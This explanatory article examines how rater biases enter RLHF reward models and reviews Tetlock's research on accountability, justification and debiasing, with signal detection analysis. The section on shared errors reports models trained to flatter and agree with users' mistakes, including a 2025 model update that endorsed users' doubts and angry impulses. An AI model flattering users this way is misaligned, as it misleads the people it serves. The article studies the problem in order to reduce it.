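# Accountability, written justification and considering the opposite as ways to reduce bias in human raters

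## Human raters, biased judgments and attempts to correct them

AI companies pay raters to score, compare or check model outputs, often to produce training data. Some of the raters' mistakes are systematic, such as favouring long or confident answers. Psychologists have studied this kind of error in many other settings, and three of the remedies they have tested are simple enough to try on raters: telling people they will have to answer for their judgments, requiring written reasons, and prompting them to argue the other side. Many studies have tested these remedies on ordinary judgments, with mixed results. Few have tested them on optimised outputs, meaning outputs that developers have selected or trained to score well with raters, so most claims about how the remedies would affect AI rating extrapolate from other settings.

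### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward function, a formula that gives higher scores to the kind of clip people preferred. The system then practised to raise its score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify by hand.

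Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with text at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine of its outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data pile up fast. From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgments and scores outputs during training. The fit rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r of two outputs A and B into a probability:

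P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model took the raters' place and reproduced their mistakes.

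Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes several ways to collect ratings, including scales from one to five for a single answer, graded comparisons with or without the option of a tie, and the thumbs-up button in a chat window. Developers mostly reduce graded comparisons to a binary label, chosen or rejected. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this work people still do for the newest models, because companies also use AI-generated labels and do not publish the proportions. But people still do some of it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, which accompanied a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

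### Why a shared error is worse than a random one

Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Training can tolerate much of this disagreement as long as the errors are random. Suppose attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but on one comparison in ten raters lose concentration and pick at random. A then wins 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). Its lead is slightly smaller, but collecting more labels still makes it clearer that raters prefer A. Christiano and colleagues included such errors in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answered at random.

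A bias that many raters share does not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace such a bias through training. Their hypothesis that distressing working conditions shift what raters reward is untested and their numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than they should be to prefer a certain style. The overall preference for that style rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three points, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce this shift. A reward model that fits the data perfectly gives the style an advantage of 0.12 in score. Training then multiplies the odds of producing it by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than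 triple, so a bias that hardly anyone would notice in the labels can become quite visible in the model's output.

Something like this seems to happen with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes the model's. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. Optimising harder, by drawing more candidate replies and keeping the top-scoring one, made agreement more common on these prompts and rarer on the others. The experiment did not test human raters, so the link to them rests on a proof under idealised assumptions and on earlier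 evidence that raters like answers that match a user's beliefs.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so the clicks are only a suspected cause.

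Random errors in human ratings can also do harm, though. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Swapping a sixth of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger one withstood about a third. With 10% swapped, accuracy on the usual check fell by less than one percentage point, which few developers would notice. Errors in the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while the same number of errors in the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Close pairs are presumably also where tired or hurried people make mistakes.

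Some systematic biases in ratings may do little harm to a reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded labels and found that shifting the labels systematically hardly changed performance. Random labels did lower it, from 0.80 on one benchmark when a quarter of the labels were random to 0.53, about chance, when all of them were. A bias that affects all outputs equally, as when everyone marks a notch too generously, need not change which output ranks higher. Bias is dangerous when it is tied to a feature that the model can produce more of, such as length or flattery.

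### What counts as a bias, and three ways to reduce it

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, so the standard has to come first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in rating data, but also notes that a detailed answer may suit one user and seem wordy to another. A rater who is swayed by length is biased if the instruction is to choose the more accurate answer, but may be doing good work if it is to choose the answer a curious reader would enjoy more. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who favoured a helpful answer containing a small falsehood could have been following instructions in the first phase and breaking them in the second.

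Measuring agreement between raters can't replace checking their ratings against a standard. Raters who all overrate confident prose will agree with each other, and a quality check that only flags outliers will pass them all.

Debiasing is any measure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to someone else. A teacher who marks essays knowing that the head of department may ask about any grade is accountable, even if the head never asks. A justification requirement is a rule that a judgment must come with stated reasons, such as a form on which a manager must explain why a job applicant was rejected. The rule applies even if nobody reads the reasons. Considering the opposite means deliberately looking for reasons why one's current judgment could be wrong. For example, a couple about to make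 an offer on a house might list everything that could make them regret it.

A rating platform could easily add all of these measures: a notice that a reviewer may ask about some of the ratings, a text field for reasons, and a prompt to argue for the rejected answer before submitting. It is much less obvious whether they would help. Wu's human experiment is a reason for caution about the text field, because it suggests that written reasons can come after the choice and have little to do with it. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and one participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

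### Better judgment or just a stricter rater

If one of these measures halves the number of wrong answers that raters approve, the raters may have become better at spotting errors or just more inclined to reject answers. A rater who rejects everything never approves a wrong answer. Researchers separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from the study of hearing and vision. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives the formulas.

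The theory treats a judgment as having two ingredients. Each output gives the rater an impression of quality, stronger for some outputs and weaker for others. Correct outputs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look shaky. The rater also has a threshold, which is how much evidence of quality an output must show before the rater accepts it. Two proportions then describe the rater's performance. The hit rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both, and lowering it raises both. To accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, a rater has to get better at telling them apart. This ability is discrimination, and its standard measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

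d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The result is the distance between the average impression that correct outputs make and the average impression that wrong ones make. At d′ = 0 the rater cannot tell them apart at all. The same two numbers also locate the threshold:

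c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Zero is neutral, a negative value means a lenient rater and a positive value a strict one.

A rater who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.10, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Suppose we try two debiasing measures, A and B, on this rater.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
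|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Measure A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Measure B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Both measures halve the number of wrong answers the rater accepts. Measure A only makes the rater stricter, so the rater also rejects twice as many correct answers as before, while measure B improves the rater's judgment.

The percentage of right judgments would not reliably show the difference. If nine answers in ten are wrong, measure A raises the rater's accuracy from 62% to 78%. If nine in ten are correct, the same change lowers it from 78% to 62%, though the rater's ability is the same in both cases. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that instructions on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Warning raters that someone will check their work could easily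 have a similar effect.

A stricter threshold can still be useful where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong rejection, as in a final check on medical advice. Measure A might be what an employer wants there, though asking raters to be stricter may well achieve the same result with less trouble. Strictness doesn't help with training data that come from comparisons, because the rater has to choose one of the two outputs anyway. Raters can still lean when they compare outputs, but in a different way. When *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applied these formulas to a test in which judges had to pick out the AI's answer from a pair, c measured their tendency to favour the first or the second position.

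d′ is independent of the rater's threshold only if the impressions from correct outputs and from wrong outputs both follow bell curves with the same spread. Testing this requires graded answers, such as a confidence from one to six, because accept-or-reject data are not enough. d′ also depends on the outputs as well as the rater. Training a model for raters' approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, which lowers d′ even if the rater is as careful as before.

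## How people respond when they must justify a judgment

A rater who expects to defend a rating may read the outputs more carefully, try to guess what the reviewer wants to hear, or look for arguments in favour of a rating already submitted. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model, in which people do all three, depending largely on their situation.

### The social contingency model

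In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) present a model of how people respond when they have to justify a judgment. The model assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who like to make up their minds quickly and with little effort. According to the model, their response depends on whether they have already committed themselves to a position and, if they haven't, on whether they know what their audience thinks.

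Suppose the teacher who answers to a head of department has not yet graded an essay and knows that the head thinks grades have become too generous. The easiest course is to grade low, which pleases the head and saves the teacher from weighing the essay's merits. Adopting the view one expects the audience to hold is called the acceptability heuristic. If the teacher doesn't know what the head thinks, this shortcut isn't available, and the teacher has a reason to imagine how someone might criticize the grade as too harsh or too kind, and to choose one that would withstand both criticisms. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. But if the teacher has already handed the essay back with a B, changing the grade would be embarrassing, so the teacher looks for reasons why a B was right, which is called defensive bolstering.

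People who introduce accountability usually hope it will make others more self-critical. Tetlock's model explains why it often has other effects, and it reconciled earlier findings that had seemed to conflict. Negotiators accountable to constituents who favoured toughness found it harder to compromise, and decision makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put more resources into a failing policy. Yet in several of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify themselves relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident.

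People can also combine these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its position, lean that way and also prepare for criticism. Audiences can disagree, as when a rater's written guidelines conflict with a reviewer's comments. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, distinguish people who work out a complicated compromise from people who pass the buck, procrastinate or leave the situation. A rater could easily avoid the judgment on a platform with a skip button.

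### Testing the model on political opinions

Tetlock and colleagues tested the model with 325 people and four controversies of the time: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups of about 40. Two groups believed their answers were anonymous, because they signed with a five-digit code and were told that researchers at another institution would analyse the data. The other six groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Two of these groups learned nothing about their partner's views, two learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and two learned that the partner was consistently conservative.

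In each pair, one group had five minutes to write down its thoughts and then marked its attitudes on seven-point scales, such as "unfair" to "fair". The other group marked its attitudes first and then wrote down its thoughts. Everyone who was going to have a conversation knew about it before starting either task.

The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many distinct considerations a person raises and how well the person connects them. One participant called the death penalty barbaric and could not understand why anyone would disagree. That response scored 1. Another felt that some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person, which scored 3 because the two considerations were not related to each other. A third scored 5 for explaining why victims and criminals see the matter differently, then saying when the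 death penalty was justified and when it was not. The score does not depend on which side a person takes. Two coders agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87), and where they differed, the researchers used the score from the coder who did not know the hypotheses.

The table shows the averages. On the attitude scale, 7 is the most liberal answer and 4 is the midpoint.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
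|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who did not know their partner's views, and who wrote before taking a stand, produced the most complex thoughts. They scored 0.49 higher than the anonymous group, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging by the reported test statistic. This is large compared with the differences between individuals but modest in absolute terms, since a score of 2 is halfway between a one-sided opinion and a bare acknowledgement that there are two sides. These participants don't seem to have simply moved to the middle of the scale to avoid an argument, since that would have brought their average attitude much closer to 4, and it only moved from 4.80 to 4.68.

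When participants knew their partner's views and wrote first, their own views moved towards the partner's, by about 0.7 points for a liberal partner and 0.4 for a conservative one. Under the model, people think less when they know their audience's views, but the results for the conservative partner fit this poorly. Participants expecting a conservative considered both sides about as much as those expecting a stranger. The share of their thoughts that fell on the dominant side was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for those expecting a stranger and 0.82 for the anonymous group. Most participants were liberal, so taking a conservative partner seriously meant thinking of objections to their own side.

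Among participants who marked their attitudes first, accountability had the opposite effect, and every accountable group wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group. This is consistent with defensive bolstering. Tetlock and colleagues had expected taking a stand to simplify people's thoughts even in private, but the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they marked their attitudes before or after writing. Commitment therefore simplified people's thinking only when they expected someone to ask about it.

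Participants who marked their attitudes straight away barely moved towards their partner's view. The researchers had also expected conformity to be almost automatic, as the word "heuristic" suggests, in which case the order of the tasks would not have mattered. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that those who did conform had spent their five minutes imagining how the partner saw the issue, and had adopted part of that view. If they are right, giving raters more time will not protect them from conforming to a reviewer whose opinion they know, and might even encourage it.

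None of the four questions has a correct answer, though, so the experiment could not show whether complex thinking led to better judgments.

### Why the warning has to come first

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave participants a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then predicted how the same people had answered 16 others. One group believed its predictions were anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them.

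The group warned early formed more complex impressions of the test-takers than either of the other groups. It also predicted their answers more accurately, and its confidence better matched its accuracy. The group warned late did not share these gains, although it had the same evidence and the same duty to justify its judgments. Tetlock had found something similar with evidence from a murder trial. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 paper that introduced the model, people relied less on their preconceptions when interpreting that evidence only if they knew beforehand that they would be held accountable.

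A likely explanation is that people interpret evidence as they take it in. Someone who reads three answers from a sociable person and decides the person is an extrovert will read the fourth in that light, and may not notice that it doesn't fit. An early warning gives the reader a reason to notice, whereas a late one comes after the impression has formed, when the details that contradict it may be hard to recall. The participants warned late had not yet made any predictions, so they had no stated position to defend. A warning may therefore stop being useful sooner than the model's distinction between committed and uncommitted people implies.

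Accountability has not always improved accuracy, even when people knew about it before making their judgments. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, asked 112 students to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was from their scores on a personality test. Half of the students knew in advance that they would have to justify their strategy to the others in a recorded discussion. Accountability brought their confidence closer to their accuracy in some versions of the task, but did not make them more accurate. Ruscio had told all the students which scores were good predictors, so they perhaps had less to gain from careful thought than a rater who must find a hidden error in an answer without such help.

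### When to expect self-critical thought

Ten years after the experiment on political opinions, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research, which by then was extensive. They concluded that self-critical, effortful thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

- whose views they do not know,
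- that is interested in accuracy,
- that cares more about how they reached the judgment than about which judgment they reached,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Most of these conditions rule out an easier way of satisfying the audience. A reviewer who knows little about the subject may accept a confident but unsound justification, and one who wants a particular verdict will not ask much about the reasoning behind it. Legitimacy instead matters because people who think a reviewer has no right to question them may resent the questions rather than reflect on them.

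Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not help. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has also objected that participants in Tetlock's studies had no personal stake in the outcome and no strong feelings about it, whereas people who want to reach a particular conclusion are unlikely to think open-mindedly. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* applies this objection to public officials. Most raters have little reason to care which of two chatbot answers wins, but they do have reason to care what the reviewer thinks of them if their pay or next contract depends on it.

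Thinking harder can also do damage, because accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant facts along with the relevant ones.

### Changing what people think or what they say

Accountability might improve how people reason, or only how they present their reasoning to others. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) draw this distinction for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. They warn that analysts who answer to politicians may drift into "sycophantic attitude shifting", supporting a politician's mistaken view of the world. In an interview with Government Executive, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move their views towards their audience's and return to their earlier views once the audience has gone.

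In the experiment on political opinions, the experimenters described the written thoughts as confidential, whereas the partner was going to see the attitude ratings. The thoughts still shifted toward the partner's views. Participants who wrote first and expected a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 in the anonymous group. Those expecting a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that people partly came to see the issue differently and partly adjusted their stated attitudes to suit the partner. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants may have used the writing time to rehearse for the conversation.

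The same ambiguity affects a study of self-grading. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had 77 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade it themselves. Students who expected to defend their grades to an expert, without knowing the expert's opinion of the essay, gave themselves an average of 6.31 out of 9. The others gave themselves an average of 6.82. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate a wish to make a good impression from a change in private opinion. They also did not compare the students' grades with an independent grade, so the accountable students may have become stricter without becoming better at telling good writing from bad.

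This may matter less to an AI company than it first appears, because only the label enters the training data. A rater who privately enjoys flattery but picks the accurate answer because a reviewer might check still produces a good label. However, Solomon, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, found that people who suppress a bias while they are accountable tend to reverse their decisions once they no longer are. For example, a manager who has avoided favouring a friend may start doing so. People who made biased decisions under little accountability tended to stick to them after it increased. A company that reviewed new raters closely for a month and then left them alone might lose most of the benefit, and one that introduced reviews late might find that biased habits were already hard to change.

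Raters can hide a preference to appear unbiased, but trying to appear unbiased doesn't help them point out errors they haven't noticed. Accountability can improve their ability to distinguish better outputs from worse ones only if it changes how they examine the outputs.

### When raters know what the reviewer wants

The experiments above concerned political views, personality questionnaires and students' essays, so applying them to AI rating is an extrapolation. Raters work from instructions, so they nearly always know something about what their employer wants. Accountability can still work in this situation, because an employer who asks for the more accurate answer hasn't revealed which of two answers that is, and the rater still has to check. In fact, one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions is that people believe their audience is interested in accuracy.

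Raters respond differently when the instructions let them predict the reviewer's verdict. Suppose a reviewer is known to like answers that cite sources, and a rater is comparing a correct answer without sources to a wrong one with four. Choosing the second is easy and safe, and requires no fact-checking. Keeping the reviewer's opinions out of the instructions may not prevent this, because people also shift towards views they can only guess, as Sedikides and colleagues note when reviewing earlier work. A few marked examples in which the longer answer always wins would probably be enough for raters to guess that the reviewer prefers longer answers.

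Following the employer's wishes is part of the job, but it does harm when raters rely on a known preference instead of checking something else, such as whether the answer is true. Because everyone on a project reads the same instructions, raters will tend to make the same mistake. This shared error would look like an improvement, because raters would agree more often with the reviewer and with one another.

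*Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. In performance appraisal, a task closer to rating AI outputs, *The social context of accountability* found that accountable raters who knew of a supervisor's negative opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings.

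The timing of the notice also matters. A notice shown after the rater has read both outputs comes as late as Tetlock and Kim's ineffective warning, and one shown after the rater has chosen a favourite encourages defensive bolstering. A notice at the start of the job avoids both problems for each new pair of outputs, but raters may still be influenced by their past judgments. Someone who has approved twenty answers in a certain style may approve the twenty-first partly because rejecting it would cast doubt on the earlier approvals.

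A platform could come fairly close to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by announcing reviews in advance, using reviewers who know the subject, and hiding the reviewers' verdicts until the rater has chosen. The hardest condition to maintain is that raters do not know the reviewer's views. Participants in the experiments faced their audience once, but raters may work for the same reviewers for months. Each correction that shows a rater where a judgment went wrong also reveals a little more about what the reviewer likes.

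## Biases that accountability reduces and biases it amplifies

Raters who know in advance that someone may question their judgments often put more effort into them. Whether this improves the judgments depends on what caused the mistakes. Proofreaders who miss errors because they rush will catch more by slowing down, but this won't help those who don't know the rules of punctuation. Those who worry about every comma may start changing sentences that were fine.

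Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability reduces bias when people already know how to judge well and only need to pay attention, and has no effect when they would need special training. They say it increases bias when the extra thought goes into information people should have ignored, or when one option is easier to justify than the others, as a compromise often is. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, similarly class accountability as a way to change people's motivation and training as a way to change their ability.

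### Errors that come from too little attention

In Tetlock's murder-trial experiment, published in 1983, 72 students played jurors. They all read the same evidence, but some read the incriminating half first, some read the exculpatory half first and the rest read a mixture. Some students learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment of the defendant's guilt, some learned it afterwards and some never expected to justify it.

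Students who were not accountable gave more weight to the evidence they read first, a bias known as primacy, although the order should not have mattered. The bias disappeared only when students were told before reading the evidence that they would be accountable. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, add that accountability improved students' memory of the evidence. Students who were not accountable had presumably skimmed the later evidence.

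Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested the role of attention more directly. Their three experiments, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, covered primacy, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring (staying too close to the first number seen). All three biases grew when people had to hurry and shrank when they feared being wrong. Stereotyping may be harder to reduce at work. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees, and found no evidence that accountability narrowed racial gaps in ratings.

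*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted the juror experiment for professional regulators, replacing the defendant with the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half suggesting mismanagement and half suggesting innocence. Tetlock's students had paused for two minutes before giving their judgment, but these participants judged straight away, and they gave the most weight to the evidence they had read last. This recency effect is the opposite of primacy, and the paper attributes both to inattention.

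In the first two rounds, with 86 students and 77 regulators, some participants received a written notice that someone would assess their judgments. Many overlooked or disregarded it, and it had no measurable effect. In a third round, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers announced that participants might have to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. The accountable participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual mistakes. A written notice would probably have just as little effect on raters who scroll past it.

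Tetlock's 1985 experiment concerned a different mistake, overattribution, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation. Students read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned whether its writer had chosen that side or an instructor had assigned it. An assigned essay is weak evidence of what its writer believes, but students who were not accountable still assumed that the writer agreed with it. Students who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions took the assignment into account much more, while students who found out afterwards did not.

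Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, later found limits to this remedy. In their first study, 80 students learned that someone had been told to write an essay against euthanasia or against the closing of British coal mines. Without seeing the essay, they estimated the writer's real opinion from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour), and they could circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt unable to say. The bias appeared mainly when the description of the research suited the topic, for example when it presented the euthanasia essay as part of a study of personality. In those conditions, unaccountable students' estimates averaged 3.3 for euthanasia and 3.6 for coal mines, while accountable students' estimates were more cautious, averaging 6.0 and 4.9.

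When participants in later studies could read an essay, accountability alone no longer removed the bias. Corneille and colleagues argue that people express a judgment to the extent that they feel entitled to it. A real essay gives them evidence to cite if asked, even though its writer did not choose which side to argue. Accountability may therefore stop people from making claims they have no evidence for, without making them notice when their evidence is misleading.

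### When effort cannot supply what is missing

Auditors routinely answer for their judgments. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, Kennedy (1993) distinguishes biases caused by a lack of effort from biases caused by the data people work with. Kennedy calls the effort-related biases "strategic" because people weigh the effort of thinking harder against benefits such as accuracy, speed and being able to justify the result. Accountability makes that effort more worthwhile. Data-related biases arise from how people use the information in their memory or in front of them. Kennedy predicted that accountability would not reduce these biases because it leaves that information unchanged.

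Kennedy tested the prediction with one effort-related bias, recency, and one data-related bias, the curse of knowledge. Accountability eliminated recency among MBA students. Professional auditors showed no recency to begin with, perhaps because they were already used to being questioned at work. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when estimating what someone else would think. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company went bankrupt may find it hard to judge what a colleague could have foreseen a year earlier. Accountability did not reduce this bias in either group.

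Raters could easily suffer from the curse of knowledge. A rater who already understands a topic may find an explanation clear when it would confuse the person who asked for it. Kennedy's result suggests that expecting a review would not make the explanation seem less clear to the rater.

People may also lack a rule that the task requires. Suppose that one company in a hundred commits fraud, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 companies, ten are fraudulent and eight of those show the sign, as do 99 of the 990 honest companies. The chance that a company with the sign is fraudulent is therefore 8 in 107, or about 7%. Many people guess far higher, and someone who doesn't know how to combine the percentages can spend longer thinking about them without getting closer to the answer.

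Changing how a problem is presented can help even when more effort does not. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) describe their earlier finding that auditors' fraud estimates were more accurate when the auditors worked with counts of companies instead of probabilities.

### How irrelevant facts weaken a prediction

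More effort can even make people worse at a task they would otherwise have done reasonably well. Earlier researchers had noticed that people make bold predictions about a student's grades when they know only how many hours a week the student studies. The predictions become more moderate when people also learn something useless, such as how many plants the student keeps. This weakening of predictions by irrelevant facts is called the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountable people would be especially prone to it because they try to take everything into account.

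Researchers recruited 160 undergraduates for two prediction tasks. In one, participants predicted the grade average of a student, Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. In the other, they judged how likely a psychotherapy patient, David, was to be a child abuser. Some read that David had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, and others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school.

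One group of participants received only these relevant facts. A second group also read irrelevant ones, for example that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, had a reputation for honesty and had never dated anyone for more than two months. A third group received additional relevant facts that supported the same conclusion, and a fourth received relevant facts that contradicted it. These four sets of facts, the two versions of each story and the presence or absence of accountability made 16 conditions, with ten people in each.

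For the irrelevant facts, Tetlock and Boettger used only items that at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated as worthless for the prediction. A second group confirmed that the items were still worthless when combined, and a third group confirmed that they did not suggest an average result.

Accountable participants learned before reading anything that they would have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview. The others were assured that nobody could trace their answers to them. Everyone had five minutes to write down their thoughts before making a prediction. Those who felt they had no useful information were told to predict a grade average of 3.0, the approximate average at Berkeley, or mark 6 on the 11-point scale for child abuse, meaning no more or less likely than anyone else. The table shows how far the average prediction was from these neutral values.

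| Facts provided | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, not accountable | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory facts added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

The irrelevant facts about Robert reduced the extremity of the predictions by 45% without accountability and by 82% with it. The predicted average for a hard-working Robert fell from about 3.6 in both groups to about 3.3 among unaccountable participants and about 3.1 among accountable ones. For David, the reductions were 38% and 82%.

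A simple averaging model gives an idea of how much weight the irrelevant facts received. The model is only an illustration and does not come from Tetlock and Boettger. Suppose that Robert's study hours, taken alone, suggest a grade at distance d from the average, and that this fact has a weight of 1. Each of four irrelevant facts suggests an average student, at distance zero, and has a weight of w. The weighted average is then:

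prediction = (1 × d + 4 × w × 0) / (1 + 4w) = d / (1 + 4w)

Someone who ignores the irrelevant facts has a w of zero and predicts d. For the unaccountable participants, d is 0.575 and the prediction is 0.315, so w is about 0.21. For the accountable participants, d is 0.62 and the prediction is 0.11, so w is about 1.16. On this reading, unaccountable participants gave each irrelevant fact about a fifth as much weight as the hours of study, and accountable participants gave it slightly more weight than the hours. David's story contained two relevant facts, so the formula becomes d / (1 + 2w), and w is 0.31 for unaccountable participants and 2.33 for accountable ones.

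The weights are imprecise because each average comes from only 20 people. If the accountable participants' average in the grade task had been 0.16 instead of 0.11, w would have been 0.72, still more than three times the figure for unaccountable participants.

### More thought or more caution

Caution about extreme predictions, which are harder to defend than moderate ones, does not explain the results. Accountable participants were slightly less confident in both tasks, but they did not always make milder predictions. When they read only relevant facts, their predictions were at least as extreme as everyone else's, and when they had several good reasons for an extreme prediction, their predictions were more extreme than those of unaccountable participants. The difference was largest for David, at 3.65 points from the midpoint against 2.65.

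The thoughts that participants wrote down show that the accountable ones found reasons to use irrelevant facts about Robert to predict his grades. One took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness suggested superficiality, and a third inferred from his tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well.

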